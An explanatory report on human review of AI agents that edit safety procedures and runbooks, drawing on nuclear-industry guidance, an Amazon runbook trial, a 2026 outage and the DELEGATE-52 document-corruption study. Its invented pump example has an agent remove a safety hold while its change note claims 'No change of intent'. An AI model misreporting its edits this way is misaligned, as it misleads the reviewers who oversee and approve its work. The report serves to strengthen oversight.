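# Oversight of AI agents that edit work procedures in safety-critical industries

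## Work procedures, and how an AI edit can damage them

A work procedure is a written, ordered set of steps that a person must follow to do a job. Nuclear plants, airlines, chemical works and drug makers keep large collections of them. Engineers at software companies use procedures called runbooks to diagnose and fix faults in a running service. *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide* (Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte) gives the usual reasons for having procedures, which are to keep work consistent, reduce human error and improve the end product.

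AI agents have begun to work on these documents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as search and file editing, to carry out a task in several steps. With access to a plant's procedures, it can find a passage, rewrite it and submit the new wording for approval. There is little direct evidence of such edits causing physical harm, and most of what is known about dangerous changes to procedures comes from changes that people made. Still, it is fairly easy to see how an edit could do damage with some idea of what a procedure contains and how an organisation changes one.

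### What a procedure contains

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) describes the parts of a procedure in detail. The department has since archived the guide, according to EFCOG (2019), a group of the department's contractors, but newer guidance makes many of the same recommendations. Contra Costa Health's *Procedures* (2024), from a Californian county with several oil refineries, also recommends a fixed template and standard wording for warnings and cautions.

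A procedure opens with a title and revision number, then lists precautions, limits and whatever must be ready before work starts. The steps follow, each beginning with a command verb and naming equipment exactly as it is labeled. Some steps include a limit, which the department wanted written as a range of readings so that workers don't have to do arithmetic at the panel. Warnings, which mark hazards to people, and cautions, which mark hazards to equipment, belong directly before the step they concern. At a hold point, work stops until an inspector has checked the result. A timed step has a space for the worker to record the start time. The department discouraged references to other documents because a worker who jumps into the middle of a second procedure can miss the precautions at its start.

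Exact wording matters in all of this. The department preferred "Drain the tank at 10 gallons/minute" to "Drain the tank slowly."

Procedures mostly leave out the reasons for their steps. The recorded reason for a step or limit is its technical basis, which might be an analysis, a past accident or a promise to a regulator. The department told writers to exclude anything useful only to reviewers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power plant procedures* (1998) argues that including reasons makes the text harder to use, so plants can keep them in separate "bases" documents. This is sensible for the person carrying out the procedure but less helpful to someone editing it later, who has to look elsewhere for the reasons.

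### Why people follow it as written

Hill and Oxstrand (2020), in *Dynamic Instructions for Nuclear Power Plant Field Workers*, observed that procedures guide most tasks at a nuclear plant, though workers follow some exactly and treat others as a reference. In the IAEA's example of a grading scheme, if work directly affects nuclear safety, is complex, or comes up less than once a quarter, the worker has the procedure at the job, reads each step before doing it, and follows the steps in order. For simpler work with no immediate consequences, the worker can consult the procedure as needed.

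One reason for such strictness is that people "can and do make mistakes", as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2010) puts it. The department replaced that order in August 2026, but the new *Conduct of Operations* (2026) keeps the aim of limiting human fallibility and its consequences. Another reason is that even a careful technician could skip a necessary step because it looks pointless. A plant's safety analysis assumes that staff do certain jobs in a certain way, and a technician in the pump room cannot see that analysis. A safety calculation in another document may depend on the step.

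The IAEA acknowledged that strict use of a detailed checklist draws attention to the individual step and away from the task as a whole, and tends to reduce critical thinking. The agency calls this danger "blind compliance". Someone working in this way may well notice a step that is impossible to carry out, but is much less likely to notice that one has been removed.

### From request to use

Because workers rely so heavily on procedures, organisations treat them as controlled documents, which means they formally manage the current version, its approval and its distribution. Change control is the process of requesting, assessing, approving, releasing and recording a change. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft maintenance add legal requirements, but the stages are much the same everywhere.

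A change to a procedure starts with a request. The IAEA wanted anyone at a plant to be able to report an error or suggest a revision, and to give a reason. This stage is meant to catch problems that only users see, such as a valve that nobody can reach from the position given in the step.

Next, a writer drafts the change. The writer is supposed to research the technical basis first, including past events and user complaints, so that the new wording preserves what was learned from them. The U.S. Department of Energy also asked for the revision history to give a specific reason for the change, and pointed out that an entry such as "general revision" gives no useful information.

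Review includes verification, validation and independent review, which are easily confused. Verification is a check on paper that the procedure is correct, complete and consistent with its sources. It should catch a wrong valve number, a limit that disagrees with the design documents, or a missing step. Validation tests whether the procedure works in use by having people try it on the equipment or a simulator. It should catch instructions that are correct but that nobody can carry out. The IAEA ranked validation methods from most to least rigorous as doing the actual job, simulation, walk-throughs, tabletop discussion, and comparing the text with similar procedures. Independent review is a check by a qualified person who did not write the change and does not rely on the writer's reasoning. It is meant to catch errors that the writer has come to believe are correct.

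A named person then approves the change, becomes answerable for it, and should stop it if any check was skipped. At release, a document controller replaces every old copy, on paper and on the network, and gives users read-only access. This guards against outdated printouts and unauthorised edits to the master file. Training is for experienced workers who would otherwise keep doing the job the old way from memory. The procedure is last tested when workers use it on the job, and some plants count the first real use as the final step of validation.

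Some plants separate changes of intent from "non-intent" changes, such as corrected typing errors, and review the latter more lightly. They have little choice because there are so many changes. The IAEA estimated in 1998 that a plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 changes a month, each taking six to eight hours to research and draft and another four to review and approve.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

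AI can enter this process at several points, and the risk depends a good deal on which.

The lightest use of an AI assistant is finding text, which leaves the procedure unchanged. NIVA, the subject of World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), fits this category as long as it only locates and quotes documents. But if an assistant paraphrases a step and a technician works from the paraphrase, the technician is in effect using an unapproved draft.

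A second use is drafting on request, where a person asks for a new section or a shorter version and the model writes it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) mentions a commercial example, PagerDuty's Scribe, which can write runbook steps when prompted.

At the third degree, the agent proposes edits without being asked. D'Antonio and Xie built such a system at Amazon Web Services. After engineers close an incident, the agent compares its initial advice with what fixed the problem and suggests changes to the runbook. Engineers decide which suggestions to turn into change requests.

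At the fourth degree, the agent publishes edits without approval. This conflicts with the IAEA's advice that only an authorised person or document control group should alter master files. The U.S. Department of Energy also now requires its nuclear operators to have methods for approving electronic procedures and controlling access to them. An organisation could still reach this degree by accident if it set a file permission carelessly.

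Moving from the second degree to the third increases the number of drafts, though a person still approves every one. On the IAEA's figures, review and approval take 800 to 1,200 hours a month at a typical plant. If agents tripled the number of proposals and each still got four hours of review, review alone would take 2,400 to 3,600 hours, about as much as drafting and review together took before. I doubt that every proposal would still get four hours, but this is only a guess.

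### An invented example

The plant, pump and edit in this example are invented. A plant has a standby cooling pump that runs only if the main pump fails. Some years ago, the standby pump failed too. After maintenance, an operator had vented air from the pump casing and closed the vent as soon as the water ran free of bubbles. Air trapped in a high bend of the suction pipe then moved into the casing. When the pump next started, it moved no water and wrecked its seals. Engineers changed the procedure to include a ten-minute hold with the vent open, and recorded the reason in a separate basis document.

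A supervisor now asks an AI agent to shorten the procedure for returning the pump to service. The agent works from the procedure alone.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 1. Open suction valve V-1. | 1. Open suction valve V-1 and casing vent valve V-2. |
| 2. Open casing vent valve V-2. | (merged into step 1) |
| 3. Hold for 10 minutes with V-2 open. Record start and finish times. | (no such step) |
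| 4. WHEN water from V-2 runs free of air, THEN close V-2. | 2. WHEN water from V-2 runs free of air, THEN close V-2. |
| 5. Open discharge valve V-3. | 3. Open discharge valve V-3. |
| 6. Set pump control switch to AUTO. | 4. Set pump control switch to AUTO. |

The agent's change note reads: "Shortened for readability. No change of intent."

The new version reads well because everything it says is correct, including the valve names and their order. Merging the first two steps is harmless, and the U.S. Department of Energy allowed writers to combine actions where this does not disturb the sequence or complicate the procedure. It forbade merging two actions that each need a signature, but these need none. Removing the ten-minute hold also looks reasonable, because the next step already tells the operator to check for air and the wait seems like padding. A technician trying out the new version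 could complete every step and would finish sooner.

Research on automatic text simplification describes errors of the same kind. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on simplified legal language, lists omission as a separate category and gives the example of a clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. The 2025 taxonomy in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* has a similar category, "loss of informative content". In *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025), a Llama model changed "2000 people" to "many people". In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025), a model replaced the Spanish word for "unbalanced" with the word for "balanced" by dropping the prefix. The model gave this wrong answer a high probability, so a filter based on the model's own confidence had difficulty removing it. These were small models, well behind the agents of late 2026, so the examples are weak evidence of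 how often a current agent would make such errors, but they show that a sentence can still read fluently after losing essential information.

### Lost rationale, silent drift and propagated error

The pump edit is a case of lost rationale, in which an editor changes or removes a step without knowing the danger it guards against. Here the reason was recorded in a document that the agent never opened, but often no such document exists. The U.S. Department of Energy admitted in 1992 that at many of its sites the basis documents were out of date, incomplete or not yet written. The IAEA noted that plants often lose a large part of their workforce after 10 to 20 years of operation, and with it the knowledge of why people do things as they do. Human editors can make the same mistake, but they may have worked with someone who remembers the wrecked seals.

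The hold could also have disappeared more slowly. Suppose one revision changes "Hold for 10 minutes" to "Hold for about 10 minutes", the next changes it to "Allow the casing to vent (about 10 minutes)", and a third to "Allow the casing to vent". A fourth merges this into the step about clear water. This is silent drift, a change in what a procedure says that builds up over several edits without anyone deciding on it. A reviewer who compares each draft only with the one before it sees four edits that each look like a small improvement. The usual change markings in the margin do not help much, since the department advised showing only the most recent revision's changes.

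*Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) reports how the wording of a set of runbooks changed over 17 weeks of agent-assisted, human-reviewed revision. The proportion of command verbs fell by 23.2%, and the density of vague words rose by 9.7%. Words of obligation such as "required" and "never" also became more common. The paper does not treat any of these changes as a fall in quality.

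Propagated error is a mistake that people or software carry from one document into other documents, or into the work of many people. The plant in the example has two more pumps of the same design, and somebody asks the agent to make their procedures match. The training department then updates its handout from the new text. The lightest form of validation, comparing a procedure with similar ones, now wrongly suggests that the procedure is correct, because all three procedures lack the hold.

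The edit may cause no visible problem on the day the operator follows the new steps, sets the switch to AUTO and signs the sheet. If the plant runs the pump soon afterwards, staff may find the trapped air with little harm done. Otherwise, it will go unnoticed until the main pump trips and the standby pump starts with air in its casing. That could be months later, when few people will connect the failure with an edit for readability.

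### The risk of leaving procedures alone

The supervisor's request is still reasonable, because outdated procedures are dangerous too. When equipment or limits change, a worker who follows the old text does the wrong thing. The U.S. Department of Energy warned that workers lose confidence in procedures that are inaccurate, out of date or hard to follow, and may stop using them. *Lessons Learned in Reviewing Processes Supporting Procedural Adherence*, a Canadian paper on nuclear plants, cites evidence that staff are more likely to follow a procedure when they see it as useful and as the quickest way of doing the job. If the pump procedure is too long, the operator may skip the wait even though it is written down.

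Keeping procedures up to date is hard mainly because it competes with more urgent work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1995) had its inspectors check that plants assess their backlog of change requests and act on the safety-significant ones in time. At Amazon Web Services, D'Antonio and Xie report, updating documentation was an expected part of on-call work, but nobody enforced it and it ranked well below fixing live faults. An agent is well suited to some of this work, such as searching thousands of procedures for every mention of a valve that the plant has replaced, or drafting the correction a technician asked for months ago.

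An AI-assisted process therefore has to be compared with the process a plant actually has, including its backlog. But the two risks are not equally visible. Operators can often tell that a procedure is outdated because the label on the valve does not match the page or a step cannot work on the new equipment. An old pressure limit may go unnoticed for years. The problem with the shortened pump procedure is similarly hard to notice, because the operator can carry out every line of it.

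## Amazon's runbooks: an AI agent that proposes edits, and an outage traced to an old page

D'Antonio and Xie tested an agent that suggests runbook edits by trying it with a team at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The team's eight engineers ran an online data reporting service and took weekly turns on call. They came from the group that developed the software, so they may have known things that the runbook left out. The team kept the runbook as text files and managed it like program code, with a colleague reviewing each change request.

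The trial lasted 17 weeks and covered 232 tickets, 203 from automatic alarms and 29 from customers. In the first phase, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 posted advice for each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. It had to search the runbook first and could then look through logs and past tickets. In the second phase, D'Antonio and Xie added the agent that suggests edits after engineers close a ticket. It treated any difference between the first agent's advice and the actual fix as a gap in the runbook, and posted its suggestions as a comment on the ticket.

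### Results over 17 weeks

The averages in this table come from dividing the total days or change requests in the weekly figures by the number of tickets.

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by agents | First advice | First advice and suggested edits |
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
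| Change requests | 28 | 21 |
| Change requests per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Words in the runbook, first and last week | 61,392 to 75,662 | 75,892 to 81,858 |

D'Antonio and Xie concluded that engineers resolved incidents faster with the system, but their figures give this little support. The average time to resolve an alarm fell from 12.9 days in week 3 of the first phase to less than a day in week 8, but it was only 2.7 days in week 1. The second phase was slower overall. The difference is larger without the slowest week of each phase, with alarms averaging 2.5 days in the first phase and 3.7 in the second. This doesn't mean that the agent slowed engineers down, because the number of tickets doubled and a single fault can produce several tickets.

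Surprisingly, change requests per ticket fell by more than half once the agent began suggesting them. (The paper's discussion gives 28 change requests for the whole study, but its tables list 28 in the first phase and 21 in the second.) Workload explains some of the fall. In two consecutive busy weeks, the team handled 48 tickets and made two change requests. But some quiet weeks had few edits too. D'Antonio and Xie concluded that an agent's suggestions cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates, which seems right.

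The runbook grew by 23% in the first phase, before the second agent was running, so that agent's suggestions cannot explain the growth. It grew by another 8% in the second phase. The engineers had complained that the documentation was too thin, as well as disorganised and vague, so the added length was partly what they wanted. D'Antonio and Xie measured organisation by counting headings, which rose only from 10.9 to 11.2 per thousand words in the first phase. They measured specificity with a score that gives more weight to terms concentrated in a few documents. The score fell from 0.579 to 0.576 in the first phase and to 0.569 by the end of the second. They were rightly reluctant to conclude much from this, because the name of a single database column, which is about as specific as a term can be, scored close to zero.

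### What the study leaves open

D'Antonio and Xie did not follow a similar team without the agent, and they give no figures for the same team before the trial. Any change over the 17 weeks could therefore have come from the agent, ordinary development work or the mix of faults that happened to occur.

More important for anyone considering such an agent for safety procedures, nobody measured whether the edits were correct. D'Antonio and Xie write that engineers accepted most suggestions, without giving a count, and that human review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook. Their evidence for the second claim is one bad suggestion that a reviewer caught. The agent had taken an idea from another service's runbook and proposed checking a log file that did not exist in this service. But reviewers could not have reported mistakes they missed. To find out how many got through, someone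 would have had to check the accepted edits against the running system, or plant errors and count how many reviewers found, as experiments on reviewers do.

The agent's instructions, which the paper prints in full, were to look for procedures, tools and situations that the runbook did not cover, and all three worked examples concern missing material. In one of them, an engineer gets around a fault by making a job skip a data field until someone can fix the underlying program. The model answer is to add temporary workarounds of this kind to the runbook. Such an entry goes out of date as soon as someone fixes the program, and nothing in the system would then remove it. D'Antonio and Xie suggested that the agent could also look for obsolete text, but they did not build this.

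Other, more careful instructions required the agent to search the runbook before recommending anything and to support each gap with an exact quotation from the ticket. A reviewer can use the quotation to confirm that an engineer took the step, but it doesn't prove that the step was necessary or that it would be safe the next time an alarm looks similar.

D'Antonio and Xie also advise keeping an agent away from its own earlier feedback, because an agent that reads its own wrong answers will repeat them more confidently. Their design stops agents from reading that feedback directly. However, once an engineer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the runbook, which the first agent must consult before anything else. Only the person who reviews the change request can keep a wrong suggestion from influencing the agent's future advice.

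### The March 2026 outage

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, unconnected with the runbook trial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes two of them. On 2 March the checkout showed wrong delivery times, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment" for the outage that stopped customers from checking out.

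Amazon later said that in one of the incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (a set of web pages that staff can edit). It said this was the only recent incident to involve AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It described the cause as a user error that its systems had allowed to have too broad an impact. Amazon did not identify which outage this was, so it would be wrong to blame the old page for millions of lost orders. NDTV linked one of the outages to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant.

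However, the Financial Times reported that four severe incidents had hit the site in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

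Some of the disagreement may be about what "AI-assisted" means, since a change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if no AI wrote any code. But the accounts still differ on whether AI played a part in one incident or in many. The deletion doesn't settle this, because whoever made it could have been removing either a mistake or an embarrassing fact. Amazon also says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims.

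They also conflict on the response. Rogelberg repeated the Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule. Canadian Occupational Safety summarised other reports of internal documents that described a 90-day period of stricter review and documentation for critical changes to about 335 important systems. Amazon's denial and these other reports could both be true if Amazon tightened the rules for critical changes in general, without singling out those made with AI.

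Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept when its own account includes wrong advice from an AI tool. Quinn (2026) made much the same objection in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon's point about the breadth of the impact is stronger, since one engineer acting on bad advice should not be able to take down a large part of a shop, wherever the advice came from.

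### From the old page to the shop

Amazon has published little technical detail, so part of the error's path has to come from how such tools usually work.

The outage began with an old wiki page. Presumably somebody changed a system or a way of working and nobody updated the page. Amazon has not said how old the page was or whether a newer one existed at the time.

The AI tool then gave advice based on the page. Many such tools search by similarity of meaning, and an old page on a subject can match a question just as well as a new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem using facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When both old and new versions were stored, a similarity search returned an outdated one first for 53% of questions. Putting the newer of the top two results first raised the share of current answers to 92.5%. But the language model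 still received the old version, and one of the two models tested answered worse than it had without the reordering.

Overwriting the old version worked much better if the software could tell that two statements were about the same fact. That became difficult when later statements used shortened names, and one common method fell from 86% to 51%. Murshed tested single sentences, and matching two long procedures that describe the same job in different words may well be harder. None of these methods helps if the wiki contains only the old page.

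Amazon's word "inferred" could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion the page did not contain. In that case the advice could have been wrong even when the page was new.

Next, the engineer acted on the advice. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date, a dead link or the name of a system that no longer exists. An agent's newly written answer can omit these clues. It's not clear whether this happened at Amazon, but the risk is a good reason to force agents to cite up-to-date sources, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends. A citation only helps if the engineer opens it, though. The page's date can also mislead, because correcting a typing error can update it even when the steps have been wrong for years.

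Finally, Amazon's systems let the engineer's action spread further than they should have. A second approver might have questioned it, and a limit on how many systems one action can reach would have reduced the damage even if nobody had spotted the mistake. Most of the reported remedies are controls of this kind. Roytburg cites an internal note with a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. These measures reduce the harm a wrong page can cause, but they don't correct the page.

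### Agents as a cure for stale documents

The outage is in some ways a good argument for letting agents maintain runbooks. By Amazon's account, the AI tool only found and interpreted text, the most limited use of AI, and the neglected page still caused harm. As more engineers get their instructions through such tools, old pages that people had learned to avoid may come back into use.

An agent is also cheap to run. The one at Amazon Web Services cost about a cent per incident, and team leads told D'Antonio and Xie that it made a neglected chore much easier. A closed ticket is a good starting point for an edit because it records what somebody did and whether the fault went away.

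*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, the company's equivalent of runbooks. In an internal study, missing information made up 32% of the problems with the guides, broken links 13% and incorrect instructions 11%. An agent that looks for gaps is well suited to finding missing information. The Amazon outage appears to have come from incorrect instructions, which are harder to find because the page looks complete.

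Unnikrishnan and colleagues built a system that writes new guides from past incidents. To stop it from making things up, they required it to copy every command character by character from engineers' comments. If an engineer mentioned restarting a service without giving the command, the system had to leave the command out of the guide. This is a sensible defence against invention, but it doesn't stop the system from copying commands that are out of date.

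Engineers were not very impressed with the guides. Of the 26 who rated them, 61.5% gave a positive rating for clarity, 42.3% for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. A question about adopting a guide with minor edits drew 13 answers that averaged 0.23, which suggests that about three engineers said yes. The sample is small and agents have improved quickly, so these ratings are weak evidence about what the best systems can do in late 2026. The gap between clarity and accuracy still matters, because people follow these guides under pressure.

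The bigger problem is how an agent like the one at Amazon Web Services chooses its work. It checks a page only when an incident leads there, so a procedure for a rare emergency can stay wrong for years. And because its instructions favour additions, it may put a correct new section next to the old one. A person or another AI tool searching the runbook can then find both, which caused trouble in Murshed's tests. An agent meant to fix outdated documents needs instructions to find the text its edit replaces, and someone has to approve the removal. Removing text brings back the risk of losing the rationale, and repeated AI editing can also lose content that nobody meant to remove.

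Neither of Amazon's services was safety-critical, and a bad edit is easier to catch and undo in software than in a physical plant. The reporting team received 155 tickets in nine weeks, so a bad instruction for a common alarm would probably be tested on a real fault quite soon, and the team kept a history of every runbook change, so it could restore the old wording. A plant may not need its standby pump for months, so an error in the pump's procedure could go unnoticed for that long, and restoring the old wording would not repair seals damaged by following the bad instruction.

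## The DELEGATE-52 experiment: what repeated AI editing does to a document

At Amazon Web Services, the agent only suggested changes and engineers made them, so the trial could not show what happens to a document when a model rewrites it many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, tested this. In their experiment, DELEGATE-52, 19 language models edited documents from 52 fields of work, and nobody checked the results between edits. After 20 edits, by the paper's measure, the three best models had lost an average of a quarter of the original content, and the average loss for all 19 was about half.

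Those numbers are alarming, but the test was deliberately hard, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered. People who review AI edits will probably find the pattern of the errors more useful than the rate.

### An edit and its reverse

Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of those by hand would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that can be reversed. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started with, so any difference in content is an error.

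The model receives each instruction in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content, they rewrite it* that the model has no information about whether it is carrying out the first or second half of a pair. Similarly, an agent that opens the current revision of a procedure can't detect that a step has been removed.

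A program written for the document's field then splits the original document *s* and the reconstructed document *ŝ* into parts and compares them. The similarity score, sim(*s*, *ŝ*), runs from 0 to 100%, and documents with the same content score 100%. The reconstructed document then goes through another pair of edits, and the process continues for a total of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The program always compares the latest reconstruction with the original, so damage from an early round trip keeps lowering the score unless a later edit happens to repair it.

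The test has 310 sets of documents. Each set has a real main document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes). The set also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of files on related subjects that none of the edits require.

A model could earn a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, and only part in 16.7%. The partial attempts may have made some scores too high, since a half-finished edit is easier to undo.

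### Recipes as the nearest thing to procedures

Of the fields that Laban and colleagues describe in detail, cooking is the closest to procedural work. A recipe has exact quantities and a series of steps, and the cook usually trusts that they are correct. Makefiles, which tell a computer how to build a program, are also instructions, but no person has to follow them.

The program for recipes gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. The score can drop sharply if a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, but it stays the same if the model writes 0.2 kg or lists the ingredients in a different order. This is a much better measure than counting changed words, which would penalise harmless rephrasing and barely lower the score for an extra zero.

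The score is still a poor measure of danger. In a recipe with twelve equally weighted steps, losing one lowers the score by a little over three points, whether the step is to add parsley or to boil the kidney beans long enough to make them safe to eat. A similar program for work procedures would treat the missing ten-minute hold in the pump example as a fairly small error. If it scored warnings the way the recipe program scores tips, they would count for less than anything else on the page.

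### Scores for the 19 models

The table gives results for six of the models. The last column is the percentage of runs with at least one critical failure, which is Laban and colleagues' term for a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
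| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

The results for Python code were far better. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" in a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models reached this level for Python. Python was the only field in which most models were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. An engineer who knows AI from programming could therefore easily overestimate how well it edits other documents.

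Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured text than on ordinary prose. In a separate test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents. Procedures fall somewhere in between, because they are written for people but use standard wording and repeat the same few verbs and equipment labels. The engineering results may not apply to them, since many of the engineering files are closer to data than to writing.

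Longer documents were damaged more. Laban and colleagues cut five large documents down to several sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each size. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. After two edits, the scores were 97.3% and 90.1%, so a short trial would have greatly understated the effect of length.

Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20. This complicates efforts to prevent lost rationale, because an agent searching for the reason behind a step will open some irrelevant files. The agent that shortened the pump procedure still needed to read one more document, and these results are a reason to give it the right basis document directly instead of the whole archive.

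Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four did worse with the tools than when they typed out the new version themselves, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% without the tools and 68.3% with them. A model with these tools could in principle write a short program that changes one line and leaves the rest alone, but GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10%. For the rest, they mostly wrote out whole files. Laban told VentureBeat that models could not yet write reliable programs of this kind for so many types of document, and that tools built for a particular file format would work better.

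Whenever a model writes out a whole file, it may damage lines that nobody asked it to change, which is a good reason to limit an agent to small, marked edits. GPT 5.2 did slightly worse on jobs that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local changes to the text. Its average score also fell from 94.0% for edits that involved one kind of operation to 82.6% for edits that combined five.

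### Why the losses slow down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the original after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept the same share of what was left each time, about 56% (0.943^10) would have remained after ten. It lost 5.7 percentage points on the first round trip and only 0.6 on the tenth.

Repetition explains some of this, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits and the models had to repeat some of them. In a separate comparison, Laban and colleagues had models repeat a single pair ten times in a row. GPT 5.4 finished with about 87%, against 67% when it cycled through several pairs. The researchers suspect that the main results would have been worse if every edit had been new. That seems plausible, and it matters for procedures because plants seldom request the same change twice.

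A mix of easy and difficult documents also slows the fall in the average score. If half of the documents never lost anything and the other half lost 11.4% of what remained on every round trip, the average would still be 94.3% after one round trip and about 65% after ten. That is well above the 56% expected if every document lost content at the same rate, because the easy documents would stay intact. These proportions are invented, but a set of fields that includes both Python and fiction would produce some effect of this kind.

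The losses continued when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%. The first score was also not a good guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. A company that chooses between two agents by trying each on a few single edits could easily pick the wrong one for documents it will revise for years.

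### Rare but large failures

Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to critical failures, and their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%. Documents therefore did not usually get slightly worse with every edit, as the average score of 71.5% might suggest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a critical failure in 38.1% of its runs, and these failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. The runs with critical failures must therefore have lost about 50 points to them, while smaller errors lowered the score by only about 3 points per run. The average score of 80.9% describes hardly any of the documents, because most stayed close to the original and a minority lost about half their score.

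This makes a trial on a few documents unreliable. Gemini had a critical failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of its runs. If failures occur at random, a trial of ten documents, with one round trip each, has about an even chance of showing no critical failure (0.935^10 is 0.51). Failures probably cluster in certain kinds of document, so a trial on simple procedures may reveal even less about complicated ones. A record of 50 good edits is also a weak reason to skip reviewing the next one.

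VentureBeat sensibly concludes that people should check the work as it proceeds instead of once at the end, because a model can perform well for several steps before it fails. Later edits also build on the damaged text. GPT 5.4 classified 8% of the edits from the lowest-scoring round trips as impossible to carry out because earlier rounds had damaged the document. In such cases, the editing model may still work with whatever text is left, which makes it harder to trace where the problem began.

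The experiment is the most direct measurement so far of something like silent drift in AI editing. After 20 edits, the content had changed even though nobody had asked for that. But most of the damage happened in sudden jumps, so a reviewer who carefully compares each version with the previous one has a reasonable chance of noticing a loss of 10 points or more. This is more encouraging than the pump example, in which four harmless-looking revisions removed the hold.

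It doesn't rule out slower drift, though. GPT 5.4 lost about 6 points per run to errors too small to count as critical failures, and some small changes in meaning would barely affect the score. If a model changed "Hold for 10 minutes" to "Hold for about 10 minutes", a program that checks quantities might find the same number in both and give full marks. To catch such changes, a reviewer has to compare the new text with the last fully verified version as well as with the latest revision.

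### Missing text and wrong text

Laban and colleagues also separated loss into deletion, where content is missing, and corruption, where content is present but wrong. They measured deletion by counting parts, such as the ingredients in a recipe, and treated the remaining loss as corruption. If a recipe scores 70% and has nine of its original ten ingredients, deletion accounts for 10 of the 30 points lost and corruption for the other 20. They could do this for 38 of the 52 fields.

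Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, gave a narrower range of 28–43% but also put Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end. Counting misses a deletion when a model drops one ingredient and invents another, because the total stays the same. The method then treats the whole error as corruption. This may exaggerate the difference between the models, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

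Deletion is the easier problem for a reviewer because a simple program can count the steps, warnings, hold points and numbers in both versions of a procedure and report any that are missing. In the pump example, it would report that six steps had become four and that the only time limit was gone. It could not distinguish the harmless merger of two steps from the dangerous removal of the hold, but it would give the reviewer a reason to check.

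Counting steps does not detect corruption, because a model can change valve V-2 to V-3 or swap two limits without changing the number of steps or the length of the procedure. The reviewer has to compare every value and label with the approved version, and with the design documents if the change is deliberate. So as models improve, the remaining errors may be fewer but harder to find.

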